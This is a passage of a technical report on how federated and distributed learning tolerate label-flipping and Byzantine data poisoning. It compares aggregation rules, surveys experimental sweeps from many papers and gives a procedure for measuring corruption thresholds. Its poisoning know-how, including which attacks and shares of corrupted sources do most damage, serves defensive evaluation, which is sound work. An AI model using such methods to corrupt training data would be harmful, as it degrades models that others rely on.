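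An early failure is plausible because of how the digits are divided. Only one honest source has images of the digit 3, so the other nine cannot confirm what it reports about that digit. The new threshold allows a failure at one quarter, which the classical limit of one half does not explain. The test did not start from a known value of B, so it does not confirm the exact formula.

The attackers in this test sent gradients with the sign reversed, which is a stronger attack than flipping labels, as the first section showed. The proof also allows corrupted sources to send anything, so neither result shows that flipped labels would do equal harm at the same share of corrupted sources. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) found that Byzantine failures hurt a model's performance on new data more than data poisoning does. In the hospital example above, flipped labels lowered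 the threshold to one quarter, but only when the corrupted hospitals held half of the relevant information, and the resulting error was finite.

Allouah and colleagues also ran a linear regression with 20 honest sources that held one data point each, using up to 19 attackers and four kinds of attack. Their upper limit on the error followed the measured error well when few sources were corrupted. When more than a quarter were corrupted, the limit exceeded the loss of the untrained model, which made it uninformative. They attribute this to loose constants in the proof, so it is not evidence that regression itself fails at one quarter.

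### When the threshold returns to one half

Later work has kept the two-scenario argument. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) constructs two problems with different best models for which a robust rule returns the same result, so no training method can tell them apart. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) restates 1/(2 + B²) as the highest breakdown point any algorithm can guarantee, explaining that a server cannot distinguish a Byzantine source from an honest one with unusual data. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) derives a lower limit on the error from just two honest sources whose losses have different curvatures and slopes.

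Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, question whether B has to be large in regression. They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, that their covariance is the same at every honest source, and that each source uses fresh data in every round. Then honest gradients disagree more as the model gets worse only because each batch gives a slightly different estimate of the covariance. With τ new examples per source in each round, B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, so their guarantee holds for any corrupted share below one half if the batches are large enough.

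This agrees with the formula for the hospitals, where B² is zero if the input has the same variance everywhere. The threshold is still lower for hospitals whose patients vary by different amounts. Toso and colleagues note that a source that knows the covariance of its inputs can rescale them to meet the assumption, but this fails at a hospital where everyone is the same age, because there is no variation to rescale. At other hospitals, rescaling changes what the coefficients mean. If each hospital measures age in units of its own standard deviation, the same effect per year becomes a different coefficient at each hospital, which moves the heterogeneity from B to G.

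Larger batches do not remove that second kind of heterogeneity. The error limit of Toso and colleagues includes a term proportional to κ times the average squared difference between the honest sources' true coefficients, which remains however much data each source has. If age affects health differently at different hospitals, a robust rule with a threshold of one half can still have a sizeable error when fewer than half of the sources are corrupted.

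## Measuring the error curve by experiment

The calculated curves assume simple data and training that runs to completion. Operators of a real system can find out how much corruption it tolerates by flipping labels on purpose, retraining, and measuring the error on clean data.

### How to run a sweep

A sweep trains the same system many times with a growing number of corrupted sources. With 20 hospitals, the steps are:

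1. Set aside test patients from all hospitals, check their labels, and use the same test set for every run. With 1,000 test patients, the standard error of an accuracy near 75% is about 1.4 percentage points.
2. Choose the flip and write it down exactly, for example "every centred score changes sign" or "every 7 becomes a 1".
3. Put the hospitals in a random order. Flip the labels of the first hospital, then of the first two, and so on, so that each corrupted group contains the one before it.
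4. Take small steps where the calculated curve bends. For a trimmed mean that drops four reports from each end, test every number from three to six and from eight to twelve.
5. Continue past one half, ideally until every hospital is corrupted.
6. Repeat the whole series with new random orders and new random seeds for training.
7. Record the overall error, the error for each class and, if the flip has a target class, the attack success rate.
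8. At every step, also train two reference models, one with plain pooling of all sources and one on the honest sources alone.

Because sources differ, each larger group of corrupted sources should include all the sources in the smaller groups. Perifanis and Pavlidis instead drew a separate group for each share of malicious clients, and attack success fell when the number of malicious clients rose from three to five.

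The settings of the combining rule should stay the same during a sweep. *FedLNS* (2026), a study of federated language models with corrupted training targets, covers shares from 0 to 40% but adjusts the trimming fraction and the Krum settings for each share. Each point on its curves for those rules therefore uses different settings, chosen with knowledge of the share that a real operator would not have.

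The honest-only reference separates the harm caused by wrong labels from the harm caused by having fewer usable patients. With 500 patients per hospital, 20 inputs and S = σ², a model trained on only the ten honest hospitals out of 20 has an excess error of about 0.004S, compared with 0.002S if all 20 were honest (own calculation). Plain pooling of all 20 hospitals, with labels reversed at the other ten, has an excess error of about S, so almost all of the harm comes from the wrong labels. The proportions can be very different if only the corrupted hospitals had a certain kind of patient.

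The sweep should include plain pooling because a robust rule can do worse. When three of ten clients flipped their labels in *FedReason* (2026), plain averaging reached 78.93% accuracy, while the median and trimmed mean reached 71% to 72% and Krum reached 52.70%. Comparing only the three robust rules would have made the median look like a good choice.

### How to read the curve

For a regression, the excess error is the measured squared error minus the honest-only error. Under plain pooling, it grows with the square of ε, so its square root plotted against ε should be close to a straight line through zero. With S = 60, two, four and eight reversed hospitals out of 20 give excess errors of 2.4, 9.6 and 38.4, with square roots of 1.5, 3.1 and 6.2 (own calculation). If the error instead rises fastest at the start and then levels off, the model is probably fitting the wrong labels as noise, and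 more rows per input should help.

An error curve that stays flat and then bends sharply upward is typical of a rule that discards a fixed number of reports. The bend should appear at the share of corrupted sources the rule was tuned for. If it appears earlier, the overall share of corrupted sources is probably not what matters. The share of patients with flipped labels, the share of flipped labels in one class, or the share of corrupted sources among those drawn in a single round may have crossed the threshold first.

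A jump in squared error when about half the sources have flipped labels suggests that the method combines sources using a median or a similar rule. A jump in accuracy at that point doesn't, because plain pooling can also produce one, so plotting both measures is best.

A wide spread in error between runs with the same share of corrupted sources often means that some runs have crossed a threshold and others have not.

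### How an average hides a jump

Suppose three of the 20 hospitals each treat 20% of all patients, and the other 17 share the remaining 40% equally. A pooled sign classifier with plenty of data is right 75% of the time until the reversed hospitals hold more than half of the patients, and 25% of the time after that. The table shows the results over all random orders of reversing the hospitals (own calculation).

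| Reversed hospitals | Orders in which the classifier has failed | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 75% | 3 points |
| 6 | 2% | 74% | 7 points |
| 7 | 27% | 61% | 22 points |
| 8 | 34% | 58% | 24 points |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 25 points |
| 13 | 73% | 39% | 22 points |
| 14 | 98% | 26% | 7 points |

Every run scores either 75% or 25%, never 61% or 39%, and each nested series has a single abrupt drop. About half of the orders drop at exactly seven or exactly 14 hospitals, but between those points the average declines so evenly that it looks like gradual damage. It is better to plot every series separately, or at least to report the number of corrupted sources at which each one drops.

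An experiment with too few repeats can miss the failures altogether. With seven hospitals reversed, there is a 21% chance that none of five random orders would show a failure, and a 4% chance that none of ten would.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found the same effect when they varied model size instead of data corruption. They trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes the runs split into a successful group and a failing group. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average rose more smoothly. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss, so it is still necessary to look at individual runs when using a finer measure.

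### Early sweeps up to one half

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues ran one of the first such sweeps in federated learning, in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020). They divided images at random among 50 participants and trained for 200 rounds, with the server averaging model updates from five randomly chosen participants in each round. They varied the share of participants who relabelled one class as another from 2% to 50%, and averaged ten runs at each share, choosing new malicious participants for each run. The table shows how many percentage points of recall the attacked class lost. The dogs come from CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, and the clothes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images.

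| Malicious participants | Dogs labelled as cats | Trousers labelled as dresses | Shirts labelled as T-shirts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.1 | −1 |
| 4% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 45.4 | 39.0 |
| 50% | 69.2 | 42.0 | 43.4 |

With 40% malicious participants, the model recognised none of the dogs, but overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs are a tenth of the test images, so the 69.2-point drop in dog recall should alone have lowered overall accuracy by 6.9 points. The model must have gained about three points of overall accuracy on other classes (own calculation), most likely on cats, since it labelled more images "cat".

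The loss for trousers jumps between 20% and 30% malicious participants, although the server used plain averaging and every participant had similar data. A likely cause is that only five participants are drawn at a time. The chance that at least three of the five are malicious is 5% when 20% of all participants are malicious, 15% when 30% are, and 31% when 40% are (own calculation). Because the results are averages, a loss of 40 points could mean that every run lost 40 points, or that about four runs in ten misclassified nearly all trousers.

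The participants drawn for the last round had a large effect on the final model. In an attack that relabelled coats as shirts, the model recognised 51.5% of coats when at least one malicious participant took part in that round, and 89.6% when none did. A sweep with random draws should therefore average the error over the last several rounds of each run. A low error after an attack has stopped is also weak evidence of tolerance, because Tolpegin and colleagues found that models poisoned only in the first 75 rounds recovered quickly.

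The harm depended on which classes were relabelled, and would have been hard to predict. Without an attack, the model mistook dogs for cats 200 times and airplanes for birds only 16 times. But relabelling airplanes did more harm than relabelling dogs at several shares of flipped sources. At 40%, the harm was 73 points for airplanes and 69.2 for dogs. Testing only the pair of classes that seems easiest to confuse can therefore underestimate the damage.

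Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, varied the share of participants with flipped labels from 0 to 50% in ten-point steps, with all participants in every round. On MNIST digits divided evenly among 100 participants, most of the defences they compared gave flat results up to 40% and failed at 50%. They also measured how much accuracy on the attacked class varied during training, using its standard deviation divided by its mean. The table compares plain averaging with the median on digits, movie reviews and CIFAR-10 photographs.

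| Attackers | Digits, mean | Digits, median | Reviews, mean | Reviews, median | Photographs, mean | Photographs, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 40% | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

On digits and reviews, the instability grows steadily under averaging, while under the median it stays low and then roughly triples as the share of flipped sources rises from 40% to 50%. On photographs, the two rules behave almost alike, and all but two of the methods lose accuracy gradually. Jebreel and colleagues attribute this to the model having about 11 million parameters, so that flipping one class barely changes a participant's overall update. This agrees with the calculation for a median when honest and reversed reports overlap.

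Their results also show why no single measure is enough. When each participant held examples of only one digit, the median had an attack success rate of 0% in most cases but poor accuracy, a failure that the attack success rate does not measure. On movie reviews, MultiKrum recognised no positive review in any round once eight of the 20 participants (40%) were attackers. Eight is the largest number of attackers that its theoretical guarantee covers.

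### Sweeps that continue past one half

In *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2021), five organisations trained a shared model to tell four types of Raspberry Pi computer apart by how long they took to run a simple function. The researchers corrupted one, two or three of the organisations (20%, 40% or 60%). Each corrupted organisation replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its labels with random wrong ones. The larger corrupted groups included the smaller ones, as they should, but the researchers added organisations in only one order.

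Plain averaging kept accuracy above 90% when corrupted organisations flipped up to half of their labels, but accuracy collapsed when they flipped 75% or more. With four classes and random wrong labels, the correct label stops being the most common one at 75% (own calculation). Accuracy collapsed even when only one organisation was corrupted, probably because the organisations had different types of computer and the corrupted one held much of the data on some type. The median kept about 90% accuracy with one corrupted organisation but lost far more when two or three flipped most of their labels. The study tested no share of corrupted organisations between 40% and 60%, so it can't show whether the median's threshold was at one half.

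Krum appeared completely stable, with an accuracy of 68.96% in every setting, because it selected the model of the same uncorrupted organisation each time. That model recognised only two of the four types, which accounted for 38 of the 55 computers, or 69%, matching the accuracy (own calculation). Zeno, which ranks updates by how much they appear to reduce the loss, reached 90.72% with one corrupted organisation, but its model could not identify the rarest type, which accounted for five of the 55 computers. Averaging the recall of the four types with equal weight would have given about 50% for Krum and 75% for Zeno, making both failures obvious.

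Ranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Federated Learning against Overwhelming Collusive Attackers*, tested attacks by up to 70% of 50 clients. The attackers swapped the labels 0 and 1. With 5% of clients attacking, the training loss settled under every method. At 70%, it diverged under plain averaging, the geometric median and FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients with similar updates. The two defences did worse than plain averaging because, according to Ranjan and colleagues, they removed honest clients by mistake, which strengthened the attack. An experiment that stopped at 50% would have missed this reversal, which the calculated curves also predict for a median.

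In the newer *FedLAD*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) varied the share of malicious nodes from 20% to 80% of ten nodes. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and AG_NEWS (news texts in four classes). Malicious nodes swapped two labels, and each result is an average of five runs. Attack success rose sharply once more than 50% of the nodes were malicious under all five existing defences tested, including the median, trimmed mean and Krum.

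The claims for the new method, FedLAD, do not agree with one another:

- In the abstract, Xiong and colleagues write that attack success stays low from 20% to 80% malicious nodes, but claim high accuracy only up to 50%.
- In the introduction, they write that the method can remain effective at 70% on datasets such as AG_NEWS.
- In their account of the measured curves, attack success rises sharply past 50% on both AG_NEWS and CIFAR-10. Only on CIFAR-100 does it stay lower until 70%.
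- They also report that accuracy drops sharply at 70% and 80%, and then that performance remains high even at 80%.

The results therefore do not support the 70% claim for AG_NEWS. At most, they support low attack success up to 70% on CIFAR-100, which the researchers attribute to that dataset's large number of classes.

FedLAD's method is another reason for doubt. It treats each node's model as a list of numbers and discards any model that is an exact weighted sum of the others. Ten separately trained networks with millions of parameters will almost never include such a model, even if eight of them were trained on the same flipped labels. In exact arithmetic, the filter would therefore keep all ten, and the result would be a plain average.

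### Sweeps that stop early

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), Khan and Abusaqer tested pooled classifiers with 5%, 10% and 20% of labels replaced by random wrong classes. They trained on 8,000 images and tested on 2,000. A linear support vector machine, like logistic regression, separates classes with straight boundaries. The last three columns give the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

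| Data and model | Clean accuracy | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| MNIST, linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
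| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The linear models lose accuracy fastest at the start. For logistic regression on MNIST, the three losses are in the ratio 1 : 1.7 : 2.9, while a quadratic rise would give 1 : 4 : 16. In pooled least squares, the extra noise from flipped labels grows with ε(1 − ε), which gives 1 : 1.9 : 3.4 (own calculation). This is much closer to the measured ratio, and plausible with 784 inputs and only about ten training images per input. The comparison is rough because the formula describes squared error in regression, not accuracy over ten classes.

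Some of the smaller differences are probably chance. The random forest on Fashion-MNIST classified 14 fewer test images correctly with 5% of labels flipped, but only four fewer with 20% flipped, and the study used one fixed random seed. The range of flip rates is also too narrow to show a threshold, which is 90% for random wrong labels in ten classes.

Many studies of federated learning test only one share of clients with flipped labels, and their results can conflict. In *Cost-TrustFL* (2025), 30% of clients had flipped labels, as in *FedReason*, but here plain averaging came last, with 68.3% on CIFAR-10 against 76.1% for Krum and 78.9% for the trimmed mean. The two studies differ in more than one respect, so a trainer cannot tell from either at what share the ranking of the rules changes.

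Testing at a single share of flipped sources can also make a rule look weak because of its tuning. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* compares its method with a trimmed mean when 20% of 50 clients have flipped labels, but the trimmed mean has a trimming ratio of only 10%. In the simplified calculation for trimmed means, that ratio leaves an excess error of 0.06S, while a ratio of 20% would leave none (own calculation).

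Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, tested their method only with 40% of clients malicious. Each client measures the shared model's accuracy on its own labels, and the server stops trusting clients that repeatedly score below average. In the main tests, the method identified every malicious client without excluding an honest one. The researchers state that these experiments do not show what happens at other shares, and that the method assumes a model shaped mainly by honest clients. If more than half the clients were malicious, the shared model could learn to predict the flipped labels, and honest clients would then score below average. Testing shares up to 60% or 70% would show whether this happens.

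Their comparison of nine methods also reports accuracy averaged over all rounds of training instead of final accuracy. Plain averaging scored 51.85% on evenly divided MNIST digits, which could mean that the model was right about half the time throughout or that it alternated between good and very bad rounds. Even at a single share, the ranking of the methods depended on the data. MultiKrum did better than plain averaging on those digits, scoring 97.45%, but worse on evenly divided CIFAR-10 photographs, where it scored 32.86% and plain averaging scored 47.21%.

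### When an attacker chooses the labels

Flipping every label from randomly chosen sources gives a realistic error curve for mistakes such as a reversed scale, but it can badly underestimate the error from an attack. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, studied an attacker who can see the current model and choose new labels to flip at every training step. The server trained logistic regression on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with plain averaging.

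With two classes, flipping chosen labels, 0.1% of them at each step, lowered accuracy by about 6%, and flipping up to 25% left the model guessing. Random flips at that share don't lower the accuracy of a pooled sign classifier when data are plentiful. With ten classes, flipping a chosen 5% of the labels lowered accuracy by 10% to 19%, compared with 2.4 points for the random flips that Khan and Abusaqer made at the same share on MNIST. The gap is large, although the exact ratio means little because the training set-ups differ.

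Each result is an average of six runs, and the spread between runs grew quickly once the attacker controlled more than about 10% of the data. For the same total number of flips, an attacker with access to a larger part of the data did more harm than one who flipped every label in a small part. Flipping whole sources is therefore a poor model of an attacker who can change a few labels in each of many sources.

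This attacker is much stronger than a hospital that mislabels its records once, before training begins. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also kept the pixels on their original scale, which may have made training unusually sensitive to a few wrong labels. Their results are best plotted beside the curve for whole-source flips, as a warning about the worst case.

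## Choosing between averaging and a robust rule

Plain averaging did better than the robust rules in *FedReason* and worse in *Cost-TrustFL*, although the corrupted share was the same in both. Peng and colleagues offer a theory of when each result should occur, proving that averaging has the better guarantee when honest sources differ from one another about as much as they differ from a source with flipped labels. Numbers below without a named source were calculated for this report.

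A robust rule can be less accurate than averaging when honest sources differ. Suppose a treatment raises the health score by one unit at eight of the 20 hospitals and does nothing at the other 12, and one of the eight reverses its labels. The server receives seven reports of 1, twelve of 0 and one of −1. The average effect over the 19 honest hospitals is 7/19, or 0.37, and the mean of all 20 reports is 0.30. The median is 0, which misses the effect because most hospitals do not have it. A trimmed mean that drops four reports from each end gives 0.25. Both rules are less accurate than the mean because they discard too much. A trimmed mean that drops only one report from each end gives 0.33, which is more accurate than the mean.

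### Heterogeneity and disturbance

As before, ḡ is the average of the honest sources' gradients. Peng and colleagues define two constants, and both must hold at every possible model:

- ξ, the heterogeneity, is the largest distance from ḡ to the gradient of any honest source.
- A, the disturbance, is the largest distance from ḡ to the gradient of any source with flipped labels.

The other assumptions are common in this field. The average loss over the honest sources has a lower bound, its gradient changes at a limited rate as the model changes, and gradients computed from single random examples have limited variance. A corrupted source may have any fraction of its labels flipped.

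The error in these theorems is the squared length of ḡ, averaged over the training steps. That length is zero at the best model for the honest sources, so if part of the error never vanishes, training has settled on a different model.

Both constants are finite in softmax regression because its gradients are bounded. If all inputs are non-negative, as pixel values are, A is at most 2√K times the length of the longest average input at any source, where K is the number of classes. When each honest source holds one class that no other honest source has, ξ is of the same order. But the proven constants are loose. With ten classes and nine honest sources, they allow A to be almost eight times ξ, so telling whether the two are close requires measuring them.

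### The error limits of four rules

Besides averaging and the trimmed mean, the comparison covers two rules not yet described in this report. FABA removes the report furthest from the current average, repeats this once for each corrupted source, and averages the rest. On the five slopes from the first section (1.7, 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 and −2.1), it removes −2.1 and returns 2.05. Centred clipping starts from a reference point, limits how far each report can differ from it, and adds the average of the limited differences to the reference point. Starting from 2.0 with a limit of 0.5, it changes the difference for −2.1 from −4.1 to −0.5 and returns 1.94.

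Peng and colleagues rate a robust rule by a number ρ, which limits how far the rule's output can be from the average honest report. The limit is ρ times the distance from that average to the furthest honest report. They show that no rule has a finite ρ once half the sources are corrupted. When the corrupted fraction ε is below one half, ρ is at least the smaller of ε/(1 − 2ε) and 1.

The error that remains after long training is then at most a constant times ρ²ξ² for a robust rule and the same constant times ε²A² for the mean. The last column of the table omits this constant and assumes that four of 20 sources are corrupted.

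| Rule | Order of the error when A is close to ξ | Proven ρ | Share covered | Limit at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | ε²ξ² | none needed | any | 0.04A² |
| Trimmed mean | ε²ξ²/(1 − 2ε)² | 3ε/(1 − 2ε), times up to √R | below 1/2 | ξ² to 16ξ² |
| Centred clipping | εξ² | √(24ε) | below 1/2 | 4.8ξ² |
| FABA | ε²ξ²/(1 − 3ε)² | 2ε/(1 − 3ε) | below 1/3 | ξ² |

The factor √R, where R is the number of honest sources, applies to models with many coefficients, and the published order for the trimmed mean omits it. The proof for centred clipping also sets the maximum length using ε and the spread of the honest reports, and a server normally knows neither.

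Compared with the best conceivable robust rule, for which ρ = ε/(1 − 2ε), the mean has the smaller upper limit on error only if A is below ξ/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25ξ at a corrupted share of 0.1 and 2.5ξ at 0.3. Compared with the trimmed mean with a single coefficient, the mean has the smaller limit if A is below 3.75ξ at a share of 0.1 or 7.5ξ at 0.3. These comparisons are between upper limits, and the actual errors may rank differently.

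Peng and colleagues show that no method can do much better, using a two-scenario argument like that of Allouah and colleagues but with only labels corrupted. Two kinds of source pull the model in different directions. Suppose there are 20 sources, four of them corrupted. In both scenarios, the server receives 16 reports of the first kind and four of the second. The four are corrupted in one scenario, while in the other they are honest and four of the 16 are corrupted. Let c be the smaller of ξ and A. The average honest gradients in the two scenarios differ by εc, so whatever model a method returns, the honest gradient at that model is at least εc/2 long in one of them. Averaging over the training steps gives a lower limit of ε²c²/8, which applies to every method whose result does not depend on knowing which sources are honest.

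When A is no larger than ξ, the mean's limit has the same order as this lower limit, so the paper calls the mean "order-optimal".

### A check on least squares

Take half the mean squared error as the loss, and let every hospital have the same input covariance Σ. As the first section showed, the gradients of an honest and a reversed hospital then differ by 2Σβ at every model, so

A = 2‖Σβ‖,

where the bars stand for length. Pooled regression settles at b = (1 − 2ε)β. The honest gradient there, Σ(b − β), is −2εΣβ, with squared length

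4ε²‖Σβ‖² = ε²A².

This is exactly the limit in the conference version by Peng and colleagues, which analyses full gradients without random sampling. So for flipped labels in least squares, the mean's guarantee is the true error, not just an upper bound. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the guarantee equals the excess error of 4ε²S.

These hospitals are identical apart from the flips, so ξ is zero. A robust rule's limit is therefore zero at any share for which it has a finite ρ, which makes it clearly better than averaging here.

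In regression, ξ reaches A only if honest hospitals differ greatly. A hospital whose own true coefficients are cᵢ lies ‖Σ(cᵢ − β)‖ from the honest average. That distance equals 2‖Σβ‖ if, for example, cᵢ = −β, so that an honest hospital's data look like those of a typical hospital with reversed labels. In the treatment example, A was still about twice ξ even though the treatment had no effect at most hospitals. ξ can reach A more easily in classification, because one source may hold only images of sevens and another only images of threes.

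For least squares, the theory also requires equal covariances. If they differ, the distance between two gradients grows without limit as b grows, so neither constant is finite. The threshold 1/(2 + B²) applies to that kind of difference when the sources are Byzantine.

### What "order-optimal at any share" allows

Peng and colleagues correctly conclude that the mean is order-optimal regardless of the fraction of poisoned sources, but this guarantee is much weaker than it seems.

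The lower limit needs a different proof when ε is above one half. In the second scenario, the honest sources of the first kind run out when ε reaches one half, and the gap between the scenarios then shrinks as 1 − ε instead of growing. A simpler pair of scenarios covers this case. In both, as many sources report gradients for β as there are honest sources, and the rest report gradients for −β. The honest sources could all be in the first group or all in the second. The two gradients differ by A, so any method leaves a squared honest gradient of at least A²/4 in one of the scenarios. The mean's ε²A² is at most four times that, so the limit has the right order.

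But A²/4 is also the error of a model that predicts the average for everyone, since its honest gradient is −Σβ. Pooled regression has the same error at ε = 0.5 and a larger error above that. With three quarters of the hospitals reversed, its squared gradient is 0.56A² and its predictions are backwards, yet it still meets the order-optimal guarantee. Past one half, the theorem implies that no rule using only the reports can guarantee much lower error, and meeting the guarantee doesn't give a trainer a useful model.

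### Ten sources, one of them corrupted

Peng and colleagues tested the theory with ten sources, one of which had flipped labels. They trained softmax regression and a small two-layer network on MNIST digits, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs. The corrupted source either changed each label b to 9 − b or, in a stronger attack, replaced it with the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability. They divided the data among the sources at random, with moderately different mixes of classes, or with one class per source.

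For softmax regression, the ranking changed with the division:

- Random division: the robust rules stayed close to the accuracy without an attack, and the mean was visibly lower. The conference version by Peng and colleagues instead describes all methods as close.
- Moderate differences: FABA and LFighter did best. LFighter is a defence built for label flips that groups the gradients of the output layer and discards the smaller, denser group.
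- One class per source: every method lost accuracy, and the mean lost least.

The mean was also best for both neural networks when each source held only one class, a setting in which the trimmed mean failed. Measured ξ rose from the first division to the third, where it came close to A, as the theory requires.

A finer experiment varied the heterogeneity through a parameter, here called h. Smaller values of h concentrate each class at fewer sources. The table gives some of the two-layer network's accuracies, in percent, when the tenth source flips none or all of its labels from b to 9 − b.

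| h | Labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 94.41 | 93.85 | 94.10 | 94.20 | 94.29 |
| 5 | all | 94.15 | 93.82 | 94.23 | 94.37 | 93.71 |
| 0.1 | none | 94.07 | 92.51 | 94.04 | 91.70 | 91.34 |
| 0.1 | all | 83.27 | 83.05 | 94.26 | 94.49 | 80.54 |
| 0.03 | none | 94.26 | 92.99 | 86.34 | 85.17 | 85.23 |
| 0.03 | all | 83.12 | 81.52 | 74.37 | 93.96 | 75.14 |
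| 0.01 | none | 94.56 | 91.64 | 86.78 | 86.81 | 80.08 |
| 0.01 | all | 85.05 | 82.78 | 77.31 | 81.62 | 72.58 |

At the most extreme setting, the trimmed mean is 14 points behind the mean before anyone flips a label. When every label at the tenth source is flipped, the mean loses 9.5 points and the trimmed mean loses 7.5. The mean loses more but still finishes ahead, because it discards nothing that honest sources send and so starts well ahead.

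LFighter is more accurate at h = 0.1 and h = 0.03 when the tenth source flips all its labels than when it flips none, probably because the method always discards some source. It discards the corrupted source if there is one, and otherwise loses an honest source's data.

Averaging is a poor choice at intermediate heterogeneity. With h = 0.1 and all labels flipped, it trails LFighter by 11 points. The corrupted source probably held most of the examples of some digit, so most of that digit's labels were wrong, but the other sources still had enough examples for the model to learn it. At h = 0.01, the loss of 9.5 points is close to one digit's share of the test images. If only the corrupted source has examples of a digit, no way of combining the reports can recover it.

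The results do not change smoothly with h, and each setting has only one accuracy figure with no measure of spread, so differences of a point or two mean little. An appendix repeats the neural-network experiments with two and three corrupted sources out of ten. The mean was still generally best with one class per source, and every method got worse as the share of corrupted sources rose. No experiment corrupted more than 30% of sources, so none tests the claim that is meant to hold for any share.

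In the conference version of their paper, Peng and colleagues recommend the mean when the data are sufficiently heterogeneous or when the disturbance from flipped labels is comparable to the heterogeneity. A trainer cannot measure either condition without knowing which sources are honest, but can instead run each candidate rule on data believed to be clean. If the robust rule loses several points there, it is discarding information the model needs.

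### Why source labels are worth keeping

Pooling is often the default because someone has merged all the rows into one file and dropped the column that says where each row came from. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, prove that this can make protection impossible. If a learner merges the data and then applies any training method to the merged rows, however robust, there is a case in which its error rate exceeds

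ε / (8(1 − ε))

with a probability above 1/20. At ε = 0.25 this is about 4%, and no amount of data removes it.

The theorem applies to classification into two classes, scored by the share of mistakes. It assumes that the candidate rules include one that makes no mistakes on clean data. They must also include two that agree on one input and disagree on another, which nearly every useful set does. The group of corrupted sources is fixed before anyone sees the data, but those sources may change both inputs and labels in any way. The result concerns the worst distribution of data, so merging may still work on a particular dataset.

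Corrupted hospitals that choose which patients to submit can make most of the labels wrong for any group smaller than ε/(1 − ε) of all patients. Suppose a rare condition affects 10% of patients, and five of the 20 hospitals submit only patients with that condition, all with the wrong label. In the merged file, the 15 honest hospitals supply 7.5% of all rows as correctly labelled cases of the condition, and the corrupted ones supply 25% as wrongly labelled cases. About 77% of the labels for the condition are then wrong, and a learner with only the merged rows will get those patients wrong. With five corrupted hospitals, this is possible for any group smaller than 0.25/0.75, or a third, of all patients. If the corrupted hospitals instead only reverse their labels, and their patients resemble everyone else's, the correct label stays in the majority for every kind of patient until half the hospitals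 are reversed.

Konstantinov and colleagues prove that if the source of each row is recorded, learning succeeds whenever fewer than half the sources are corrupted. For every pair of sources, their method finds the largest difference between any candidate rule's error rates on the two. With N sources in total, it keeps a source if this difference is small between that source and at least N/2 others, then trains on all the rows from the kept sources. Each kept source must resemble at least one honest source, so its data can do little harm. The method does not require the value of ε.

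Reversed hospitals are easy to spot this way because a rule that is right for 75% of an honest hospital's patients is right for only 25% of a reversed hospital's. With nine of 20 hospitals reversed, the method keeps the 11 honest ones, since each resembles ten others. With ten reversed, every hospital resembles only nine others, so the method keeps none, and the failure is at least visible. With 11 reversed, it keeps the reversed hospitals and drops the honest ones.

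Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error above the best candidate's is at most

1/√(km) + ε/√m

for k honest sources with m rows each. With 15 honest hospitals out of 20 and 500 patients at each, this is 0.023, compared with 0.045 for a hospital that trains alone, so honest hospitals gain from sharing even with five corrupted partners. More hospitals do not remove the second term. Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed corrupted share, the error can vanish only if each source supplies more rows.

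These guarantees assume that honest sources draw their data from the same distribution, and the proofs don't account for computing time. Finding the largest difference over all candidate rules can be very slow for a complex model. Still, recording each row's source takes only one extra column, and it allowed the median of separately fitted slopes to do much better than minimizing absolute deviations on the merged rows.

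### When corruption rates differ and are known

Sometimes a trainer knows that sources are not equally reliable, for example from past audits. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, study data in which each row has its own known chance of corruption. They find that it can be best to set a threshold t, discard every row with a higher chance, and treat the rest as if all had chance t. In linear regression with d inputs and noise variance σ², the excess error of this approach is at most proportional to

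σ² × (d/N(t) + t²),

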